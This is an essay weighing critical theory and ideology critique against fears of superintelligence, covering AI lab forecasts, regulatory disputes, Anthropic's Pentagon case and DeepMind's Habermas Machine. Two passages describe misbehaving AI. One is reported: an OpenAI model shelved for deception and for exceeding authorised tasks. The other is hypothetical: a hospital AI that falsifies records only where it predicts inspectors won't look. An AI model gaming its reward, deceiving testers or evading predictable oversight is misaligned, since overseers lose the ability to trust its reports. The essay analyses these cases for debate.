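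The gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published also matters to anyone who suspects that forecasts hide decisions. Brinsa recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly exceed that figure. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

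This evidence shows that progress had not stalled by October 2026 and that people close to the industry could also guess too low, but not that progress will continue at this speed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers had thought alarmist. Forecasts with specific dates may be a bad guide to policy, but they can also turn out too cautious.

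### Warnings from Frankfurt

Members of the Frankfurt School tried to anticipate the future themselves, so they can hardly have rejected all anticipation. Friedrich Pollock, the Institute's economist, warned of lasting unemployment in a 1956 book on automation. Adorno wrote in *Negative Dialectics* that no universal history leads from savagery to humanity, but that one does lead from the slingshot to the megaton bomb. He was describing a tendency that people might still interrupt. Delanty and Harris refer to the first generation's "prognoses" about technology, and think recent work on digitisation and surveillance appears to confirm them.

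Hans Jonas, a philosopher whom Schuster and Woods admire although he was outside the school, defended gloomy predictions. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that when a technology could endanger humanity's existence, people should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. He thought it would be unjust to mock someone for predicting a disaster that did not come, because the purpose of the prediction is to prevent the disaster. Jonas's rule is too strong as it stands, because people can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost any invention, and from the decision to do without it. Jonas also opposed permanent decisions that would bind every later generation.

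Schuster and Woods take up that last point in their criticism of Brassier, who hopes that socialists will use technology to remake the human condition. They reply that such technologies "may evolve beyond human control", and that people might then be unable to revise what they had done. Although their book opposes existential-risk studies, this is the kind of conditional warning that alignment researchers make about AI.

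## Is the fear of superintelligence an ideology?

A conditional warning can be sound and still benefit the companies it concerns. A chief executive who warns a government that AI may escape human control also tells investors that his products are powerful. Many critics conclude from this that the fear of superintelligence is an ideology.

These critics are right about some of the ways people present the danger. For example, claims that superintelligence is inevitable hide decisions that companies are making. But most of these critics ask who gains from the fear or where it came from, and the answers to those questions cannot show that the danger is unreal.

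### Three ways for a belief to be ideological

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three things people may mean when they call a belief ideological. Critics may object to the belief's content, because it is false or confused; to its function, because it supports domination; or to its origin, because people hold it from motives they could not admit. Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994) reprints the relevant chapter.

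Geuss described four confusions that can make the content of a belief ideological. All four turn up in talk about AI.

| Confusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Mistaking one kind of claim for another | Treating experts' personal guesses as measured probabilities |
| Mistaking a social process for a natural one | Saying that superintelligence is coming whether people like it or not |
| Mistaking one group's interest for everyone's | Assuming that all of humanity wants to colonise space |
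| Not noticing that a belief fulfils itself | Racing to build AI because rivals are bound to race |

A belief's function is a less direct objection to it. The belief that rulers are too ruthless to resist helps to keep them in power, but it may also be true. Geuss points out that beliefs can even hide a social conflict without being false, by drawing attention elsewhere. He therefore asks why such beliefs should be called a delusion, and answers that the people who hold them would give them up if they knew what the beliefs did. People may give up loyalty to a king for this reason, but they rarely have reason to give up a belief about a danger. For example, someone who learns that the fear of smallpox made money for vaccine manufacturers has no reason to think that smallpox is harmless.

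The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how it arose. Geuss accepts that a belief's disreputable history is a reason to examine it with more than usual care. He thinks an objection based on that history could go further only if a hidden motive were someone's sole reason for holding the belief. On recognising the motive, that person would see that he had no reason left to believe it. Otherwise, discovering the motive is like discovering that you have been doing good deeds out of vanity, since the deeds may still have been good.

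So a critic who wants to show that the fear is mistaken has to object to its content. The other two objections can help the critic decide where to look for mistakes, and Geuss thought that the interesting theories of ideology connect at least two of the three.

### Who gains from the fear?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in a December 2025 essay for Noema that talk of superintelligence turns questions about layoffs, bias and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control. He says it also lets the heads of AI companies pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority". In his view, even the usual forecast that human-level AI is five to twenty years away is convenient, because it is close enough to justify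 investment now and distant enough to put off accountability.

His best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and most of the board left. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside the rhetoric of superintelligence when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

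In AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi and colleagues explain why this particular fear would suit a company. If AI stays controllable, profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. Either way the company faces no near-term financial consequences, whereas rules against emotional manipulation or for lower energy use would cost it money now. They also describe how funding spreads the idea. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good), has directed $336 million to AI safety research.

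All this is evidence that the fear has been useful to companies, but functionalist theorists of ideology usually claim more than usefulness. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) describes their view as holding that ideologies exist because they support unjust social orders. Umbrella sellers gain from a forecast of rain, but meteorologists don't make the forecast for their sake. O'Sullivan would have to show that people keep believing in the danger because the belief helps companies, and that fewer would believe in it if it stopped helping them. He does suggest how this might happen, since universities want industry money and young researchers go where the jobs are. That could explain why so many people study the danger, but it explains less well why someone who has read the arguments finds them convincing.

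O'Sullivan's evidence about regulation also fits his theory badly. One of his examples of how the fear has shaped policy is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order put its strictest duties on companies with very large models, requiring them to share technical information with the government and show that the models stayed within safety limits. This is an odd result if the fear protects companies from regulation. O'Sullivan could reply that mild rules about future machines spared the companies harsher rules about present ones, but then he would need to name a harsher rule that was likely to pass without the fear.

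### A slower pace, or regulatory capture?

O'Sullivan and AlgorithmWatch at least imply that companies will talk about superintelligence while doing so does them no harm, but will go quiet or resist once the warnings lead to binding limits on them. Several events in 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for in September.

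Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation in November that would require companies with the most advanced models to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

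Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Established companies can benefit even from strict rules if these hurt their competitors more. Suppose that outside testing cost every AI company $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on testing, but one with $100 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule for commercial reasons, even if its chief executive also sincerely feared AI.

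Whether Amodei's plan works like this depends on details. If the law covers only the most advanced models, most small companies avoid the cost. A waiting period gives competitors a chance to catch up with the leader, unless they then have to wait just as long themselves. The power to block training could be used against Anthropic itself, and a company that only wants to keep others out would not usually ask for that. People can check Sacks's charge by looking at whom the final bill covers, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether Anthropic still supports the bill if Congress removes the parts that favour large companies.

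Sacks and O'Sullivan are equally suspicious of the companies' motives but want very different policies. Among other reforms, O'Sullivan wants developers to have to demonstrate that a system is safe before they deploy it, and wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. These reforms are closer to Amodei's plan than to a lack of rules. So a follower of O'Sullivan who rejects the plan merely because Anthropic might gain from it would also be giving up some of what O'Sullivan wants.

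In September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

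OpenAI's decision to shelve the model counts against AlgorithmWatch's claim that worrying about misaligned AI costs a company nothing in the near term. The cost was modest, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have shelved it too. A much better test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted while its competitors sold something similar.

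The employees' letter is harder to explain by profit, because many employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value if the pace slowed. A suspicious reader might say that the letter flatters its signatories by telling them they are building the most important machine in history, and that they asked for tools to control the pace without promising to stop work. Someone who takes the letter at face value would answer that it was sensible to ask for an international effort, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used the threat of leaving to bring back a chief executive. If the signatories of the new letter threatened to leave unless their companies slowed down, that would be much better evidence of what they believe.

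### When no evidence would count

The suspicious reading of AI companies can become impossible to refute. Critics can say that a company opposes regulation to protect its profits, or that it supports regulation to capture the regulator. They can call the company reckless for releasing a risky model, or dismiss a decision to hold the model back as what O'Sullivan, writing about Anthropic, calls "safety theatre". Any of these judgements could be right in a particular case, but a critic who is ready to find fault with whatever a company does is no longer learning from its actions.

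Suppose a reader thinks it 70 per cent likely that Amodei's warnings are mainly a commercial device. She thinks an executive with that motive would have a 20 per cent chance of proposing that the government be able to block his own training runs, and a sincere one a 50 per cent chance. Once Amodei proposes this, her estimate should fall to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 48 per cent. These figures are invented, and she may reasonably choose others. But if she thinks both kinds of executive are equally likely to do anything Amodei might do, her estimate will stay at 70 per cent whatever he does.

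People who believe in the danger can protect their view in the same way. They may take a chief executive's call for a slowdown as proof that he is frightened, then say that competition forces him to carry on building. They may call a model misaligned if it deceives its testers, yet suspect it of hiding its aims if it behaves perfectly. A model really could hide its aims, but researchers who rely on that possibility need to say in advance which results would reassure them.

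A complete answer about motives would not settle whether the danger exists. OpenAI's test results matter more to that question than its reasons for acting on them. If the reports are accurate, one of the most experienced companies in the industry trained a model that behaved in ways it did not want, which supports the premise that training is unreliable. The company also noticed before the release, so the case does not support the further premise that developers may miss such failures. Outsiders can't tell how serious the deception was without seeing the tests.

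### Where did the fear come from?

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrot paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build artificial general intelligence to a cluster of beliefs they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Torres, people who hold these beliefs hope to create a superior "posthuman" species and spread it through the universe. Gebru and Torres connect this hope with eugenics in a paper introduced on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

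In the 2023 Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguishes two meanings of "existential risk." Most people take it to mean the risk that everyone will die. Bostrom used it for anything that would prevent humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, which he once defined partly as economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. To show how much the two meanings can differ, Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to reproduce and feed themselves, because then there would still be a chance of reaching the stars.

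Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom's definition also counts a fair and sustainable society that made no further major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Many people would be glad to live in that society. The definition presents what a small group wants as the interest of humanity, so its content is ideological, regardless of who thought of it.

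But people can fear superintelligence without this definition. Torres agrees that if AI could really cause human extinction in the ordinary sense, people should care, because they and their families would die. A parent who has never heard of cosmism can worry about that. Norbert Wiener worried around 1960 about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, long before the effective altruism movement existed.

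In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects to the label because people often accept one of the seven beliefs without the others. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Showing what is wrong with the hope of a posthuman paradise won't affect that person's reasons for worrying.

The TESCREAL theory also doesn't fit Geuss's account of origin very well. Geuss had in mind motives that people could not acknowledge without losing their reason to believe. Bostrom, however, published his hopes openly in "Letter from Utopia". And according to Torres, the same bundle of beliefs drives the race to build AGI and inspires the people who say it must be stopped at all costs. If so, knowing that someone belongs to this tradition isn't enough to infer what they want to do about AI, let alone whether they are right.

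### Is the belief itself confused?

Torres also argues against the content of the fear. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI system releasing tiny factories that make nerve gas, or mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets. Yudkowsky imagined artificial bacteria that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Torres finds no plausible account of how AGI could do any of this. Torres thinks people weaken their case when they reply that a superintelligence would invent technologies indistinguishable from magic, because once magic is allowed, nobody can say what the machine would do, including whether it would harm us.

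This is a fair objection to these stories, and to anyone who says that a superintelligence is beyond understanding and then predicts its behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the argument that people could permanently lose control, because that wouldn't require killing everyone or any new physics. A system that already ran much of a country's industry, communications and weapons could make itself very hard to remove by ordinary means. Torres would be right to ask how it came to run them, and the most likely answer is that people put it in charge.

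Bareis and colleagues reviewed the content of 81 academic papers on existential risk more systematically. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They used a coding sheet with questions about how the papers defined AI and its risks, how they treated time and probability, and which material and social conditions they discussed.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treated AI as a rival that overtakes humans in a series of contests, like those in chess and Go. A considerable share associated the loss of control with consciousness or sentience, which they often simply assumed machines would attain. Authors also tended to slip from writing about AI to writing about AGI without clearly defining AGI. Bareis and colleagues detect an almost messianic confidence in some of them.

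The papers also made many numerical predictions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculated that systems built from language models could bring the likelihood of catastrophe down to about 0.05 per cent. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think that figures like these give a false impression of objectivity and turn their authors into "experts". AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about surveys of AI researchers. If you toss a coin a thousand times, you can measure how often it lands heads, but a survey about machines that don't exist collects only personal judgements. Treating these judgements as measurements is the first of Geuss's confusions, and researchers can avoid it by calling their numbers guesses.

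The review is good evidence that much of this literature is careless. It doesn't show how common each fault is, because it mostly reports findings with words like "many" rather than with counts. It also acknowledges that critics seem to publish outside the two databases. The best arguments that superintelligence is dangerous may also appear elsewhere, since the review notes that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

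Bareis and colleagues conclude more than this evidence supports. They call the futures in these papers "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and deny that they are plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. But most of the faults they found are in the papers' reasoning. A paper that expects danger when machines become conscious is badly argued if it never explains why they would become conscious, yet the argument about goals and power includes no claim about consciousness. Bareis and colleagues also write that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. If so, a bad argument for one of them leaves it about as likely as it was before.

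One complaint in the review does bear on whether the danger is real. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, energy, money and political conditions that AI needs. Thorstad, an exception, argued that hardware is improving more slowly and research is becoming less productive, so machines may never improve themselves at the rate that many authors expect. If he is right, the premise about capability is doubtful. Evidence can settle this question, whatever anyone's motives are. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is some evidence against him so far, although a shortage of chips or electricity could still slow progress.

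A University of Chicago thesis, *The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), uses the Frankfurt School to explain the fear as reification. It argues that people's anxiety about AI is a response to social relations that have taken the form of a technology, not to the technology itself, and that AI seems alien "because we fail to recognize ourselves in what we have made". This would be the second confusion in Geuss's list, in which people mistake their own activity for an outside force.

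This is probably partly true as an account of how people feel. A warehouse worker whose handheld device sets her pace, and may get her dismissed if she falls behind, experiences her employer's decisions in the form of a machine. She has good reason to find machines threatening, even if she doesn't know Bostrom's arguments. The theory would be easier to assess if someone tested it, for example by checking whether people who work under such systems fear superintelligence more than others do.

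People can make something entirely by themselves and still be unable to control it. They design, build and pay for a dam, but it can still burst and flood the valley. Knowing that people built it helps us decide who is to blame and how to build the next one, but it doesn't make the water less dangerous. One paper in the review's sample, by Leggett, compares uncontrollable AI with a corporate market machine that already manipulates people and whose single goal is a return on capital. If Leggett is right that people have already created one system that escaped their control, it should seem more likely that they could create another, even though critics could use the comparison to suggest that people who fear AI are really afraid of capitalism.

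A critique of an argument's content can fail by addressing a claim the argument doesn't make, as Grba's objection to Bostrom does. Grba sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would invent the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom argues instead that the system would seek power only as a means to whatever goal it already has.

AlgorithmWatch objects, more convincingly, that people who calculate existential risks may overlook those with complicated causes. In its example, human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves governments unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues say it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is. If they are right, alignment researchers should spend more effort on protecting democratic institutions. That would still be no reason to think misaligned AI is less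 dangerous, and governments that can't cooperate would be worse at dealing with it.

Someone can therefore avoid all four of Geuss's confusions and still fear superintelligence. She can say that companies choose to build it, that her estimate of the risk is a guess, that she doesn't want to colonise space, and that an agreement could stop the race. She would still need an answer to the premises about goals, power and training, which ideology critique doesn't supply.

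### The critics' own interests

The opposite belief, that the danger is mostly hype, also serves some groups' interests. A company that wants to train larger models without outside testing would benefit if governments believed it, and so would an administration that has promised the industry fewer rules. Researchers who study bias or surveillance may get more funding if politicians lose interest in extinction. As with the fear, the fact that some groups benefit from the belief doesn't show that it is false.

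The origins of skepticism about superintelligence can be just as dubious. Many people would like to think that no machine could surpass them, and a scholar who has spent a career on human creativity has a particular reason to hope so. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the word TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles about eugenics, which could explain why eugenics is so prominent in their theory. They may have found the connection because they were looking for it, but the connection could still be real.

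Critics can also fall into the first of Geuss's confusions by treating a judgement about priorities as one about facts. "We should deal with present harms first" is a claim about what matters, while "superintelligence is not a plausible danger" is about what could happen, so a person can consistently accept either one and reject the other. O'Sullivan mostly separates the two, and writes that his proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Readers who cite him as having shown that it won't arrive are going beyond his argument.

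Ideology critics have good reason to be most suspicious of what powerful people want others to believe, but they can't use that suspicion to choose between these two beliefs, because both have powerful supporters. The heads of AI companies are very powerful, and Sacks, who is on the other side of this dispute, is an adviser to the president.

Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. This is good advice, and it applies to nearly everyone in the debate, including people whose job is to study the social effects of technology. Buchanan and Levinson raise the more general problem that if ideology distorts what people in a society believe, critics who live in that society need some reason to think they have escaped it.

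Buchanan and Levinson suggest studying people who managed to see past the prejudices of their time, such as the first British abolitionists. Buchanan found that these people tended to be privileged, in that they could withstand losing their old associates and had enough influence to make others listen. Both well-paid engineers who sign an open letter about the danger of their own work and tenured professors who call the danger hype fit this description.

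## What in the alignment project would critical theory reject?

Critics can object to alignment research without questioning anyone's motives, by asking whose aims an aligned system would pursue. Alignment researchers often answer "human values". Critical theorists have good reason to doubt that humanity has a single set of values, and to object when a company or government chooses for everyone else. They have much weaker grounds for dismissing the technical question of whether a system has the aims somebody chose for it.

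### Two tests for an ethical question

*The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), a Marxist essay in the journal &&& (Triple Ampersand), rejects the alignment problem as researchers usually state it. The essay applies two tests to any ethical question about technology: whether it takes the existing economic order for granted, and whether it would lose its point if society owned the means of production. The essay classes a question that fails as "bourgeois morality", meaning norms that make capitalism look natural.

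Hiring programs are the essay's clearest example. Researchers who try to make them fair assume that people must compete for wages. If workers owned industry in common and organised work according to need, there would be no such competition to make fair.

The essay also rejects the goal of aligning AI with human values, because it assumes that people share those values when capitalism divides them into owners and workers whose interests conflict. For example, a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon leaves the arms industry untouched, even though it seems to protect everybody. The only alignment question the essay accepts is how far a technology serves the interests of socialism.

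The argument about class is partly right. A warehouse owner and the warehouse workers want different things from the software that sets the pace of work. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), one common target of alignment research is a system that does what its operators intend. Such a system would serve the owner's interests more reliably than a human supervisor, who might ignore a worker taking a rest, so better alignment in this sense could leave the workers worse off.

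But people with conflicting interests can also have common ones. Neither the owner of a warehouse nor its workers want it to burn down. Marx and Engels observed at the start of the *Communist Manifesto* that class struggles have sometimes ended in "the common ruin of the contending classes". A superintelligence that harmed everyone in pursuing its own aims would have the same result.

The two tests also prove less than the essay claims. A union treasurer who works out how long the strike fund will last takes wages for granted, and her question would lose its point under socialism, but it is still a good question for a socialist to ask. The essay applies its second test to fairness but never to alignment. Instead, it claims that people can begin to ask about AI's alignment with humanity only once they understand humanity's interest as socialist. If so, the question can't lose its point under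 socialism, because that is where it starts to make sense.

### A publicly owned laboratory

Suppose a country has socialised its industry, and a public laboratory trains a very capable system to run hospital admissions. After a long debate, the citizens agree that patients should be treated sooner without anyone's care getting worse. The laboratory has no shareholders, publishes its failures and can take as long as it needs.

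The engineers can't put the citizens' agreement into the system directly. They have to reward something measurable, so they choose short waits in the hospitals' records. The system learns to shorten the recorded waits by delaying when patients go on record. The engineers notice and start sending inspectors to one hospital in ten to compare the records with what patients remember. They penalise every false entry so heavily that the system never gains by cheating at those hospitals.

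Suppose the system can tell which hospitals the inspectors will visit, perhaps because they ask for files in advance. With honest records everywhere, 60 per cent of patients appear to get treatment on time. With honest records only at the inspected hospitals, the figure is 60 per cent there and 90 per cent elsewhere, for an average of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90 = 87 per cent. Training therefore favours the dishonest policy, which every citizen would reject. It would help if the engineers made the inspections harder to predict, but a more capable system would also be better at predicting them.

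Ownership isn't part of this calculation. Socialist planners have had the same trouble with people. In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured their output in tonnes. A Marxist could fairly answer that Soviet managers had careers to protect and that workers had no real control over the plan. But the hospital system has no career to protect, and it still cheats. Urbanomic recounts a story that Norbert Wiener used to make a similar point, in which a poor family wishes for money on a magic monkey's paw and receives the insurance payment for its dead son. Disagreement about what to wish for didn't cause the family's trouble.

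Public ownership could still make such failures rarer. Employees without shares have less to lose by reporting a fault, and a laboratory that isn't racing anyone can test for longer. But a socialist country with rivals might hurry as much as a company does, as the Soviet Union did when it built nuclear weapons.

So the essay's second test separates two problems: who chooses a system's aims, and whether the system has them. Socialism might largely solve the first, but engineers would still have to get the system to have the chosen aims.

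### Do the two problems ever come apart?

Critics can reply that the technical problem has never arisen on its own. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* quotes Herbert Marcuse's claim that interests in domination "enter the very construction" of technology and aren't imposed on it later. On this view, engineers already take a side when they decide what to measure. The laboratory rewarded short waits because administrators record them. A hospital run by its nurses and patients might never have reduced good care to a number. Similarly, companies train chatbots on users' approval partly because approval is cheap to collect and good for business.

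That is a fair account of how many actual systems came about. But two problems that always occur together can still need different remedies. If other people took control of AI from its current owners, they could choose better goals, but without a reliable way to train systems to pursue those goals, they would fail to achieve them too. To show that there is only one problem, critics would have to describe a way of organising training that closes the gap between what people reward and what they want.

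Other critics who draw on Marx deny that AI is getting out of control. They argue that people attribute a will to machines they don't understand, as they did with home computers in the 1980s and do now with Alexa. They say somebody always directs the development of technology, and cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "behind modernization are always the modernizers". One of their examples is Neom, a planned high-tech region in Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has political reasons to build it quickly. They conclude that a few people already control AI, so better algorithms and moral philosophy can't solve what is a problem of power.

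This argument confuses two kinds of control. A crown prince can decide whether to build a system, how fast and for what purpose, and still be unable to predict what it will do. The same critics concede that even the engineers who build language models don't fully understand them. The hospital system can falsify its records without having a will in these critics' sense.

The critical theorists' practical advice is better. Alignment researchers mostly ask how to build a system well, but the public may not want the system at all. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2022 to let the police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision within days after protests. Research into making the robots obey would not have answered the protesters.

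### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who sets a model's limits came before American courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to concede (Hendrix, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026).

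Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. The government can use this label to keep a company out of defence contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by barring its other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

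The government based its case on authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the military, "not a tech company". A Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid these uses of Claude than about what Claude should do.

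A critical theorist could agree with half of the government's case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, so an elected government has a better claim to decide how an army fights. But Anthropic's limits would also have protected people from their own government, and neither those people nor foreign civilians had any part in the negotiations. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) reports that four human rights and technology groups filed a brief supporting neither side. They argued that Anthropic's "red line" on fully autonomous weapons overlooks the danger to civilians from the military's semi-autonomous use of AI. This is a more useful objection to "human values" than the argument that classes have nothing in common, because the groups could name the people whom both sides had left out.

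The courts have disagreed. In late August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

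The technical problem also came up at the appeal hearing, where Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon decide whether to trust the product. But the model would have been just as much of a black box if the Pentagon had written Claude's limits itself.

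### Norms that everyone affected could accept

Habermas's test for norms, the core of his discourse ethics, offers critical theorists a way to say who should choose. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he required that everyone affected by a norm be able to accept the consequences and side effects it would foreseeably have for each person's interests if everyone followed it. He also adopted rules for the discussion, under which anyone who can speak may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express wishes and needs, and nobody may use force to prevent this.

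A general and a company lawyer might both accept the rule that a military AI system should do anything its operators may lawfully ask. But a civilian who lives near the fighting could object that the rule puts her at risk, and discourse ethics requires them to answer her. Her agreement wouldn't count if she gave it out of fear or without knowing what the system does.

This objection to "human values" differs from the one in &&&. The Marxist essay treats people's interests as fixed by class. Habermas thought people can change their view of what they want when others challenge it, so researchers can't simply collect values by survey and build them in.

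Some alignment researchers agree with much of this. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that even someone who had found the true morality would be unlikely to persuade everyone else of it, and that building a single moral doctrine into powerful technologies could lead to domination. Anthropic avoids naming a doctrine in its constitution for Claude, and instead hopes the model will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent" (quoted in Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution*). People disagree about what a virtuous agent would do, even though hardly anybody would object to that sentence, and Anthropic decides which answer to train into the model.

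Agreeing on a rule's wording doesn't settle how to apply it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites evidence that people who label training examples disagree even when a rule's text seems clear. It argues that alignment should therefore be a continuing dialogue, with a record of how people interpreted the rules so that others can criticise it.

Habermas's test is hard to apply because billions of people can't hold one discussion, and some of those affected aren't born yet. Voting is easier, but majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to choose between rules A, B and C. From best to worst, Ann ranks them A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever rule they choose, a majority would rather have another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general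 result of this kind, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites work that finds similar obstacles to choosing alignment targets democratically. These obstacles would remain in a classless society, because people there could still rank the rules differently.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to make discussion practical for larger numbers of people. Their AI mediator, which they named the Habermas Machine, is designed to write a statement that everyone in a group with opposing views will endorse. Participants work in groups of about five and never speak to one another.

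1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Its voting rule can usually find a winner even when majorities go round in a circle, and it prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
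4. Participants rank the best statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements in response, and participants vote again.

The voting rule can change which statement wins. Suppose four of five people give statement X seven points out of seven and the fifth gives it one, while all five give statement Y five points. X wins on total points, 29 to 25, and also wins a ranked vote, four to one. But Y wins under a rule that looks only at the least satisfied person. In their follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that an earlier version of the system tried both the total-points rule and the least-satisfied-person rule. They see the voting rule as a visible setting that designers can change, for instance to give minorities more weight. A follower of Habermas would ask who gets to choose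 the rule.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as the human mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for good statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

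Deliberation with the machine also left groups less divided. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of the question rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Support moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the machine's statements still reflected dissenting views. On average, 29 per cent of a group's members held the minority view. That view had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms, as measured by how closely the texts matched.

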